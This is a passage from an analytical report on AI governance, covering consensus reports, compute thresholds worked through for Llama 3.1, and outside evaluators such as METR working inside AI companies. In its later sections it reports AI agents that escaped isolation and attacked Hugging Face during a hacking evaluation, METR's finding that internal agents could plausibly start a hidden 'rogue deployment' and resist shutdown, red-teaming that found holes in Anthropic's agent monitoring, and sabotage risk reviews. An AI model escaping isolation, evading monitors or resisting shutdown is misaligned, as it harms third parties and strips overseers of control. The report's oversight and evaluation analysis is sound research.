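|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report* | The chair picks the writers, and governments nominate the advisory panel | No, but a nominee can have an objection printed | Governments receive it before AI summits and need not act on it |
| EU code of practice | The European AI Office picked the chairs | Not line by line, but the Commission and member states had to accept it | Companies that sign can use it to show they obey the AI Act |
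| UN panel | The Secretary-General proposes and the General Assembly appoints | No | It goes to all 193 member states and to the UN's dialogue on AI |
| IPCC | Governments and organisations nominate, and a bureau of experts selects | Yes, in the summary, but scientists can veto changes | It informs climate negotiations |

One benefit of letting governments edit the IPCC's summary line by line is that, once they have endorsed it, they are not supposed to dispute its contents again in climate talks. No government has to accept anything in the two AI reports. But an IPCC assessment takes six or seven years, and a report on AI that took that long would describe systems no longer in use. Approval has also become harder as climate policy has become more political.

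Governments agreed more readily that the UN panel should be independent of large technology companies, but Oweke notes that four of its 40 members work mainly for such firms in the United States. In Bengio's other project, company staff can review drafts but can't join the writing team. The four UN panel members may know things that academics don't, and they can't outvote the other 36. They could still block a finding if the panel requires near-unanimity, and the resolution doesn't specify how much agreement a finding needs.

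Governments received a preliminary UN report on AI shortly before their first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. One finding was that most countries, including rich ones, lack the technical expertise to assess the most capable new models. These countries have the most use for a shared report, because they can't check the companies' claims themselves. A fuller report is due in 2027, according to *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, a Reuters article in The Standard.

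These documents are less independent than they look. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, co-chairs the UN panel and led the European code's working group on technical ways to reduce severe risks. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired another of the code's working groups and is a senior adviser to the *International AI Safety Report*. Experience in one project is useful in the next, but when all three documents describe a danger as serious, a government should not count that as three separate opinions.

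### A proposal for NeurIPS

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) separates three tasks: producing evidence, summarising it, and forming a consensus on what it supports. Bommasani, who helped write Bengio's *International AI Safety Report*, considers it the best available summary but argues that it can only record agreement that already exists. He thinks nobody has a proper process for creating agreement, and he wants NeurIPS, the largest machine learning conference, to set one up. He wrote the paper before the UN panel was formed.

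Bommasani chose NeurIPS because a consensus needs broad participation by experts and a reputation that outsiders respect. More than 16,000 people attended the conference in person in 2024. AI summits, by contrast, depend on politics. In 2023 the American vice-president said at the Bletchley summit that governments should address the full range of AI risks, and in 2025 her successor said at the Paris summit that he had not come to talk about safety.

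He proposes three trials, each cheap enough to abandon if it fails:

- a standing group that works on consensus all year and reports at the conference
- a special track for papers that survey researchers' views or explain why studies conflict
- debates at the conference, with surveys of the participants before and after

He also suggests two subjects. The first is which evaluations policymakers should trust, since the EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest models to use tests that reflect the "state of the art" and researchers have not agreed which tests do. The second is computing power thresholds, such as the one in President Biden's executive order, which applied to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Some researchers defend such thresholds, others think computing power is a poor guide to danger, and a third group would combine it with other measures.

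Bommasani expects many researchers to object that policy is none of NeurIPS's business. He answers that the conference already helps to form scientific consensus through peer review, that it already accepts papers on policy, and that its scope has always grown. The last two points show that NeurIPS can cover policy, but not that it should take a position on it. Its reviewers accept a paper because they judge it good enough to publish, and they may accept another that reaches the opposite conclusion. A statement in the conference's name would be new, and researchers who disagreed with it might resent being counted as supporters.

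Bommasani's choice of subjects is a better defence, and his answer succeeds for tests. Whether a test of hacking skill measures what it is supposed to is a scientific question, so a regulator has good reason to ask machine learning researchers. The case for asking them about thresholds is weaker, because the choice of threshold depends partly on how many companies a government is willing to burden. He acknowledges that how much burden an evaluation may impose is a matter for policy, and the same is true of a threshold.

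The other objection is that AI researchers disagree too much. Some expect machines to replace all human labour by 2027, and others regard AI as an important but normal technology. Bommasani replies that climate scientists also disagreed strongly at first, and that people with opposed views can still agree on better measurements and on how to reduce their uncertainty. The climate comparison is the least persuasive reply, because climate scientists spent decades studying the same planet, while AI researchers study systems that companies replace every few months. The other replies are convincing because they don't require anyone to settle the argument about 2027.

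However, his own example counts against part of his case. He cites an emerging agreement, described in the *International AI Safety Report*, that the danger of releasing a model openly should be judged by how much it adds to existing dangers. This shows that researchers can reach agreement, but they did so here without NeurIPS.

Two practical problems remain. NeurIPS depends heavily on the AI industry for money, and many of its participants and some of its leaders come from companies. Bommasani would handle this the way the conference handles conflicts of interest in peer review. But a reviewer with a conflict can pass one paper to someone else, while nearly every company researcher has an interest in which tests a regulator requires. Participation could also be low, as it was in the 2019 survey of NeurIPS and ICML authors, and a statement from a small minority would not represent the field.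 Still, the survey respondents' trust in scientific associations suggests that many would take such a process seriously.

NeurIPS does not appear to have adopted any of the three trials.

### Scientists from rival states

When governments are hostile to each other, small meetings of senior scientists can be easier to hold than large conferences, which require visas and public debate. The best-known series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, began in England in October 2023 and brings together Western and Chinese researchers. Participants have included Bengio and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, who also advises on the *International AI Safety Report*.

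At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, the participants discussed "red lines" that AI developers should not cross. They agreed, for instance, that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, or help people design weapons of mass destruction. At a later meeting in Venice, they urged governments to prepare together for AI emergencies.

Chatham House argues that such exchanges can make discussions of safety less political, because scientists are more used than politicians to admitting uncertainty and having others check their claims. But it acknowledges that some scientists bring political views to their work, and that governments can quote experts selectively or blame them later. A Chinese or American researcher may also hesitate to contradict official policy in front of foreigners.

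The dialogues have produced agreed statements and given scientists contacts they can keep up when official talks stop, but they have not produced a commitment that binds any government or company. Official decisions are also hard to trace back to the dialogues, because participants advise governments directly as well. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes the United States and China moving further apart in 2026, with China building up its own proposed World AI Cooperation Organization. The scientists can't reverse that, but their list of red lines would give negotiators a starting point. Any agreement based on the list would need a way to check whether a developer had crossed a line, which would require access to the developer's models and internal systems.

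## 2024 to 2026: what expertise policy institutions need

Governments have passed rules that assume technical checks nobody yet knows how to carry out. In the position paper *Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance*, Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) searched five official documents for such assumptions: the EU's AI Act, President Biden's executive order, the White House's earlier Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and two Chinese regulations, one on recommendation algorithms and one on deepfakes and other synthetic content.

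### Requirements without tools

| Area | What a document asks for | What researchers lacked in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | EU: data for high-risk systems with "appropriate statistical properties" and attention to bias | An agreed definition of fairness |
| Computing power | EU and US: developers report very large training runs | A way to verify whether someone is training a large model |
| Models | EU and US: developers test for serious risks | Tests for many of those risks, and confidence that existing tests measure the right thing |
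| Output | China: recommendation services "transmit positive energy" | A method that makes a model keep to chosen values every time |

Engineers might one day fill the gap on computing power, for instance with chips that report how many calculations they perform, but they can't fill the gap on fairness. Two statisticians can agree on every number in a hiring dataset and still disagree about what a fair employer would do with it. Similarly, under China's rule, an official has to decide what counts as positive before an engineer can train a model to produce it. Reuel, Soder and colleagues accept that governing AI involves choices about values, but they list these gaps alongside the purely technical ones.

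The American part of the comparison is out of date. The Blueprint was never binding, and Trump revoked Biden's order. The European requirement to test models still applies. METR's three very different results for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that the doubts about tests were justified.

The position paper calls on machine learning researchers to work on the missing tools and to work more closely with policymakers, whether as part-time advisers, on standards committees or in full-time posts. Soder's *The Need for Technical Research & Expertise in Support of AI Governance* gives the example of risk management standards. Writing one requires people who can judge whether a safeguard works and is practical, as well as people who can identify the danger. Standards bodies get most of their experts from industry, so without outside researchers, companies largely write the standards they will have to meet.

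The paper cites American figures on new AI PhDs to show how few technical people governments have. Fewer than 1% went into government, while over 65% joined companies and over 25% stayed in universities. The figures come from a survey published in 2017, before governments set up AI institutes, and leave out experienced researchers who move later in their careers. They are good evidence of where young researchers preferred to work then, but weaker evidence of how well governments are staffed now.

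### The field of technical AI governance

Two of the position paper's authors, Anka Reuel and Ben Bucknall, led a much larger project to list missing research. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) defines technical AI governance as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI". The journal version followed in April 2025. Its 33 authors came from universities, think tanks and AI firms such as Cohere and Hugging Face. Earlier overviews, including Dafoe's 2018 agenda, had concentrated on social and political problems.

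In a talk shortly before publication, Bucknall (2024) described three uses for this work. It can identify a problem that needs a policy, as when progress in AI video makes convincing deepfakes more likely. It can inform a choice between policies whose success depends on technical details. It can also enhance what governments can do, for example by giving auditors better tests for models they can't look inside.

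The taxonomy combines four targets (data, computing power, models and algorithms, and deployment) with six capacities that people governing AI need. Assessment, access, verification and security apply to each target separately, and the other two capacities apply across targets.

| Capacity | What it involves | One open problem |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Judging what a system can do and what harm it may cause | Removing harmful images from a public dataset without showing people where to find them |
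| Access | Letting outsiders examine systems and data | Giving researchers records of how people use a model without exposing the users |
| Verification | Checking claims about a system | Proving that a developer trained a given model on a given dataset |
| Security | Preventing theft, tampering and misuse | Building models that resist malicious modification |
| Operationalisation | Turning principles and laws into procedures and standards | Translating a broad goal into a requirement that a regulator can enforce |
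| Ecosystem monitoring | Following how AI and its effects change | Measuring AI's effects on the environment |

The problem with harmful images arose with LAION-5B, a dataset of web addresses and descriptions of images, not the images themselves. If its maintainers delete the addresses of abusive images, anyone who compares the old and new lists can see where to find them. A method for deleting addresses silently would prevent this, but a developer could also use it to hide other changes from people who check datasets. An engineer can build such a tool, but someone else should decide who may use it and who should check the people using it.

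"Engineer" is also too broad a job title for policy institutions to hire by. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues match the problems they list to seven technical backgrounds, from machine learning theory to hardware engineering. They match cryptographers with six of the eight problem areas in verification, but don't match specialists in applied machine learning with any. A think tank that wants to help verify compliance with an AI treaty could therefore hire someone excellent at building language models and still lack the cryptography skills it needs most.

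The authors warn that many of the tools are speculative and that some goals conflict, since wide access to a system can make it less secure. Tools for monitoring AI chips could reveal secret training runs, but a government could also use them to spy on people who use the chips legitimately. Solving every problem on the list would not settle how to govern AI.

### Llama 3.1 and the threshold

A single calculation shows where technical work ends and other kinds begin. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. For many language models it is roughly

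C ≈ 6 · P · D,

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the model. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone can download, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so

C ≈ 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25.

Meta reports the same figure in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It is almost four times the 10^25 operations above which the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" and requires its developer to evaluate it, report serious incidents and protect it from attackers. The figure is well below the 10^26 threshold for reporting in Biden's order. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes 10^26 as the level that has become a standard for extra scrutiny.

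The calculation is easy for Llama because Meta published both numbers and the model uses all its parameters for each token. Many newer models use only some of theirs. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, lists Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion at a time and trained on 17 trillion tokens. With the 13 billion active parameters, the formula gives 1.3 × 10^24, far below the European threshold. With all 400 billion, it gives 4.1 × 10^25, slightly more than Llama. The smaller figure is correct because the model computes only with its active parameters. A lawyer who took the formula from an official document and used the total parameter count would overestimate the result by a factor of about 30.

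### What the formula leaves out

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain the formula, but recommend it only for some large models that use all their parameters at once. A company may instead multiply the number of chips by the time they ran, their maximum speed and the share of that speed they reached. It may use any method that it believes is accurate to within 30%. This margin hardly matters for Llama, because a figure 30% lower would still be above the threshold. But a company that estimates 8 × 10^24 doesn't yet have to notify the Commission, although the true figure could be 1.04 × 10^25. The Commission expects such a company to keep monitoring its total.

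Llama's 3.8 × 10^25 covers pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems, increasingly with reinforcement learning. The Commission's general rule is to count all computing that contributes to a model's abilities. Its annex on training compute doesn't mention reinforcement learning, but the rule appears to cover the computing used for the attempts a model makes while it learns. Companies may leave out the computing used to train a separate model that scores these attempts.

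Synthetic data, which a model generates for use in training, can also add to the total. Suppose a developer has a model of Llama's size write a trillion tokens and trains on the best tenth. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so writing all the text takes 8.1 × 10^23 operations, while training on the best tenth takes only 2.4 × 10^23. Applying the formula only to the training text would miss more than three-quarters of the computation. The Commission therefore counts the computation used to write the discarded text too. However, it doesn't count the computation used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because it may be impossible to tell such data from other public text. A company close to the threshold could apparently lower its total by publishing its synthetic data, though competitors could then use it as well.

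Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model after its release normally takes on the legal duties of a provider if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would mean training it on about another 5.2 trillion tokens. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are currently so large. A company that doesn't know the original training compute and can't estimate it has to use a much lower limit for such models, 3.3 × 10^24 floating-point operations.

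The one-third rule is easy to apply, but the size of a change is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that fine-tuning can remove safeguards built into a model, and fine-tuning usually takes a small fraction of the computing used to train the original. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), written for the Commission, proposed looking at how the model's behaviour had changed. That would be closer to what regulators care about, but someone would have to test every modified model. The one-third rule is also only an indication. The underlying question is whether the change significantly affects what the model can do or the systemic risk it poses, which leaves room for legal argument about a small but dangerous change.

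None of these totals includes the computing power used to run the finished model. A model that produces many answers and picks the best, or reasons at length before it answers, can do more than its training compute would suggest. Ansari writes that an ability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10^24 in a model that makes many attempts. His figures are illustrative, but he is right that the European and American thresholds don't count the computing used to run a model.

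The AI Act partly makes up for this by letting the Commission classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds. According to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre proposed the number of users as one measure. Engineers can count a model's users, but social scientists are needed to judge how many would make its mistakes a danger to society.

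### Who has to answer which question

| Question about a model | Who is needed | The Commission's position in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| How much computing did training take? | Engineer | Any method, if accurate to within 30% |
| Which computing counts? | Engineer and lawyer | Whatever contributed to the model's abilities, with listed exceptions |
| When must the company notify the Commission? | Lawyer | Within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold, even if training isn't finished |
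| Can the company contest the classification? | Lawyer, with an engineer's evidence | Yes, if it shows that the model isn't among the most advanced. Its safeguards are not a defence |
| Is 10^25 still the right threshold? | Economist, with an engineer's forecasts | The Commission may change it |

A lawyer would also notice two things about Llama that the formula doesn't cover. Meta released it before August 2025, so the company has until August 2027 to comply with the Act. The Act also exempts some open models from certain duties, but not open models with systemic risk.

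The last question in the table has become urgent. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) also reports fourfold yearly growth in training compute. At that rate, a developer whose largest model took 10^24 operations would reach 10^25 in about 20 months. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the European threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

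An engineer can forecast how many models will pass each possible threshold. An economist can estimate what the duties would cost a small company and whether they would protect large ones from competition. Someone accountable to voters has to decide how much risk justifies that cost. The Commission had already made a similar choice about the lower threshold at which a model normally counts as general-purpose. It raised that threshold to 10^23 operations after a consultation, partly because the models below that level came from university groups and research non-profits that it didn't think the Act should cover.

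### What to employ, borrow or ask several people about

The Commission got much of its technical advice from outside. Its Joint Research Centre published six studies by external scientists in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). One, by Erben, Negele and colleagues, proposed that companies notify the Commission when they commit resources to pre-training. The guidelines likewise tell companies to estimate their total training compute before pre-training starts. The study also proposed regular reviews of the threshold, but the outside experts had no power to make the Commission act, and it had not promised such reviews by April 2026.

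An institution can only use such advice well if its own staff can follow it. One that works on AI regularly should employ people who can:

- estimate a model's training compute and notice when someone else's estimate has left something out
- read a law together with its guidelines, including the deadlines, exemptions and burden of proof
- explain who can change a rule, by what procedure and how long it would take
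- write a precise question for an outside expert and tell whether the answer deals with it

Few institutions need full-time specialists in cryptography, chip design or training very large models, and most would struggle to keep them busy. They can borrow these skills through joint papers, secondments or commissioned studies. The same is true of experts on particular dangers, such as how laboratories handle pathogens, and of economists who can model how a rule would affect competition. A think tank that specialises in one of these subjects should employ its own specialists.

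Institutions should not rely on a single expert for some questions, such as how closely training compute tracks danger. According to Ansari, the machine learning researcher Sara Hooker regards the relationship as unstable and thinks compute thresholds are shortsighted. Ansari calls the study by Erben and colleagues, including Lennart Heim, the most technically detailed defence of thresholds. Hooker and Heim both co-wrote "Open Problems in Technical AI Governance", so ignorance of the field does not explain their disagreement. A minister who asked only one of them might mistake a well-informed opinion for settled fact.

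Other questions of this kind include how fast AI will improve, whether a particular test measures a particular risk, and how much the computing power used to run models will matter. Staff should ask several people who disagree, find out who pays them, and report the disagreement along with any conclusion.

### More engineers or more lawyers

Reuel, Soder and colleagues support their call for technical staff with the case of the Boeing 737. Engineers at the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft, did not fully understand the flight-control software implicated in two crashes. The agency treated the software as low-risk, so it did not check it more closely. The case shows how dangerous it is for a regulator to misunderstand a technology, but the agency already had engineers, and the paper also mentions its limited resources and pressure from industry. More engineers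 would have helped only if they had enough time and information to study the software, and enough authority to insist on changes.

The position paper's search was also limited to technical gaps, so it can't show that these are more serious than legal or institutional ones. A lawyer who read the same five documents for missing powers, unclear duties and weak penalties might have found just as many gaps.

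Earlier collaborations often depended on knowledge that machine learning researchers lacked. Middlebury's analysts knew which extremist texts to use in testing GPT-2, and specialists from American security agencies judged whether the 2024 hacking puzzles were realistic. When Tantum Collins arrived at the White House, he knew a great deal about AI but did not know what the Department of Energy did. In the Llama example, the engineer's work takes a few minutes, and most of the remaining questions concern law or economics.

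Meta published its figures, which made the engineer's job in that example easier than it usually is. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that existing rules rely on self-reported company figures, and that no jurisdiction it examined has an independent technical way to check them. When a company publishes nothing, finding out how it trained a model is mostly technical work that legal skill cannot replace.

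Ansari finds that research on governing computing in use lacks expertise on both sides. Some computer scientists treat governance as an engineering problem, and some policy scholars treat the technology as a black box. As a result, people propose technical tools without laws to use them and legal duties without tools to enforce them. Hiring more of either group wouldn't fix this unless the two groups worked on the same proposals.

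The right mix of expertise depends on what an institution does. One that tests models or verifies companies' claims needs engineers first, and of several kinds. A think tank that drafts legislation needs at least one engineer who can catch mistakes before publication. After that, it would probably gain more from a lawyer who knows the relevant agency, or a specialist in biosecurity or labour markets, than from another engineer.

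METR and Britain's AI Security Institute, with their large technical teams, fit this pattern in 2026. The institute advertised that summer for a technical programme manager, which suggests that it needs people who can organise research as well as understand it. Both organisations exist largely to test models, so their staff lists are a poor guide for a think tank that mainly writes about law. If it copied their mix of staff without their access to unreleased models, its engineers would have much less to work on.

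## 2025 to 2026: outside evaluators working inside AI companies

Even a policy institution with good engineers can examine only what an AI company lets it see. Testing a model doesn't reveal how the company uses it internally, what the company's monitoring has caught or how fast its research is moving. From late 2025, companies let a few outside evaluators read internal records and interview employees, and by autumn 2026 evaluators had desks in company offices. Companies expanded evaluators' access faster than their freedom to publish what they learned.

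### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

A risk report is a company's written argument about how dangerous its models are and why its safeguards are good enough. In October 2025 METR reviewed a pilot report from Anthropic on sabotage, the danger that a model would deliberately undermine the people it works for. Anthropic gave METR non-public evidence through existing internal documents, written answers to questions, and interviews with key employees. METR tried to mark every conclusion that relied on this evidence. It also warned that its methods would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the review.

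In March 2026, METR published a review of another sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6. That month it also described a more adversarial exercise, in which one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. According to METR, the tester found several new vulnerabilities. The result didn't depend on Anthropic's account of how well the monitoring worked.

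The most critical review came on 8 May, when METR (2026) judged that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The section dealt with the danger that AI systems will speed up the development of more powerful ones. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used its model, but METR thought the answers were little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the sample size and the wording and coarseness of the questions, and cited its own earlier finding that people's answers to such surveys are poorly calibrated. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would speed up research substantially before it could do all of the work.

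A labour economist could have made the objections to the survey without knowing how Claude works. They show that Anthropic had not established that the danger was low, but not that it was high. In an updated version of the review, METR noted that Anthropic's report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out, so readers could not tell whether it would have supported Anthropic's conclusion.

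### A report on four companies

The company chose the question in these reviews, but METR chose the one for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. The report examines whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running by themselves without anyone's knowledge or permission.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their written reasoning, along with non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided what non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the joint report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication, without seeking their approval.

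METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that agents in February and March plausibly had all three to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it highly robust against attempts to shut it down. It expected this to change substantially within months.

The exercise covered whole companies because an agent could cause this kind of harm before any public release. It also gave policymakers evidence about four competitors at once. But to get the companies to take part, METR let them withdraw silently at any point before they had approved the disclosure of any information. All four named companies stayed, but readers can't know whether another company started and then withdrew.

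METR disclosed other compromises. It needs good working relationships with the companies, so it contested relatively few redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stood by its conclusions, and its candour makes them easier to believe. But a regulator with limited staff would want comparisons to decide which of the four companies to inspect first.

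METR keeps secrets for four competing companies, so it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted even within the organisation (METR, 2026). It applies this policy to its relationships with companies and its funding as well as to technical secrets.

### The Hugging Face attack and the September pledges

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate. METR reported on 26 August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although the agents were supposed to be isolated from each other.

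Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR writing in a personal capacity, cites this investigation as a model of openness. METR published an appendix on its methods, though not its prompts or code. Cotra (2026) claims in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that anyone who reads the report carefully can interpret the incident about as well as she can. Companies also find it harder to present an incident selectively than a general argument about safety, because outsiders already know that something went wrong.

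On 12 September Dario Amodei called on the industry to improve AI more slowly. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that in his essay he also supported placing outside evaluators inside the leading companies and named METR as a suitable one. The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that the company would give independent evaluators "employee-like access".

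Later that month Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the accord as a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. This is a weaker promise than Altman's, because a company could apparently keep it without letting anyone see its internal messages or talk freely to its staff.

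Neither chief executive's pledge had settled who would control publication. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic had recently become more open in the talks, according to a Reuters article published by CNA as *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The two sides disagreed because some facts, such as how a company trains its models, can be both valuable secrets and important evidence about risk. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its terms the next day.

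### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access.

| Tier | Access | Publication | Redaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio) | Information for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | Anthropic can withhold approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed | Anthropic can require redactions, and the evaluator can dispute them publicly |
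| Third (METR) | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have | No approval needed | Similar to the second tier |

Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal systems. It encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remained off limits. Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's findings on risks, incidents and the company's practices. It can still require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR can publicly question those redactions as long as it doesn't reveal the removed material.

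SecureBio has much weaker rights. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic has to approve what SecureBio publishes. SecureBio's own published terms let a developer remove confidential information but not unfavourable results. Anthropic's approval power is compatible with those terms only if Anthropic never uses it to block such results. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review.

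Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, on model evaluations, adversarial testing and checks on whether models behave as intended. CNA reports that every partnership except METR's is at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. A big consulting firm could supply far more people than METR can, but its business is selling services to companies, which gives it a stronger reason to keep a client happy.

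Evaluators with employee-level access have as much to read as employees do, so the size of their team matters. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs welcomed the arrangement but thought six people could not audit a company like Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he predicted that they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal reviews, training records and incident reports, and that some of this material would go unread. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was more enthusiastic and hoped such access would become standard.

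Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, led OpenAI's 2019 report on releasing GPT-2. She said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Hugging Face was itself in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

### How fast Anthropic was improving its models

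METR published its first major findings from inside Anthropic on 5 November, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment began on 12 August, before Amodei's pledge, and Anthropic regards it as separate from the embedded programme. It is still the best available test of what an outsider with deep access can learn and tell the public.

METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. If each model helps build the next one faster, dangerous abilities could appear suddenly, before governments or the company had prepared for them.

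The equivalent of about two and a half METR staff worked full-time for eleven weeks. METR held about 15 interviews and received benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and headcount, records of code changes, staff surveys, and internal documents about research done by AI alone. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information that it considered too sensitive. METR believed that the two Anthropic employees who worked most closely with it were the company's best-informed researchers on the subject.

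The main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR divided the growth rate of Anthropic's scores since October 2025 by the growth rate before then. A ratio of 1 would mean no acceleration, and a ratio of 2 would mean Anthropic now makes as much progress in one year as it used to make in two. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives several versions of the estimate.

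| How METR estimated the speed | Multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index scores | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, with other reasonable choices in the analysis | From 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The lowest figure in the table, 1.1, would mean almost nothing had changed. METR said the 1.4 might have arisen because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, in which case the 1.9 is partly an artefact, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, and messier work could be improving at a different rate.

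METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but thought other factors had probably been important in late 2025. The distinction would matter to anyone writing a rule. Suppose a law applied once AI itself had doubled the pace of a company's research. If research now moves at twice the old pace and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI the pace would be

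1 + 0.2 × (2 − 1) = 1.2.

AI would have multiplied the pace by 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7, and the law would not apply. If the true acceleration were 3, which would not surprise METR, AI would have multiplied the pace by 3 / 1.4, or about 2.1, and the law would apply.

Staff gave much higher figures for their own work. In informal polls and interviews, those using the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Staff using Claude Mythos 5 had reported half that figure a few months earlier. METR found these answers hard to interpret, as it had the staff survey in February's risk report. If the answers were accurate, a twelvefold gain in individual productivity had only doubled the pace of progress, so something else must have been limiting the research.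 Staff may also have overestimated the gain.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the November report, a broader right than it has under the terms it announced in October. METR submitted about 100 pages and could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the missing material includes the analysis of bottlenecks, meaning anything that might stop the acceleration, such as a shortage of data or of computing power for experiments. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind several times as it received more detail and was not confident in this assessment. The economist Ben Jones expects bottlenecks to hold back innovation, but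 he can't get this evidence, which he would need to test his theory on the company where it matters most.

METR wrote that the public "must rely on our judgment more than we consider ideal". It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. That makes it riskier for readers to take METR's word, because another competent team could have reached different conclusions from the same documents, which only METR's team has read.

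Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said that the details were commercially sensitive, and that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. Anthropic was also preparing that month to sell its shares to the public, which made commercial secrets especially valuable. The safety reason is a good one, but it justifies the same redactions as the commercial one, so an outsider can't tell how much of the missing evidence Anthropic would have published if only safety had mattered.

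The access did produce one finding that nobody could have made from public documents. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet" by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the confidential version. It put its central estimate just below 2 and called that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall speedup above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the confidential version that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97.

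In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models of 15 July was low. But METR thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold, and that the public report had understated the acceleration. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, but a reader who saw only "not yet" would have thought Anthropic was further from its threshold than Anthropic itself believed. Anthropic allowed METR to publish this, which is evidence that it did not use redactions simply to suppress criticism.

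### OpenAI's four agreements

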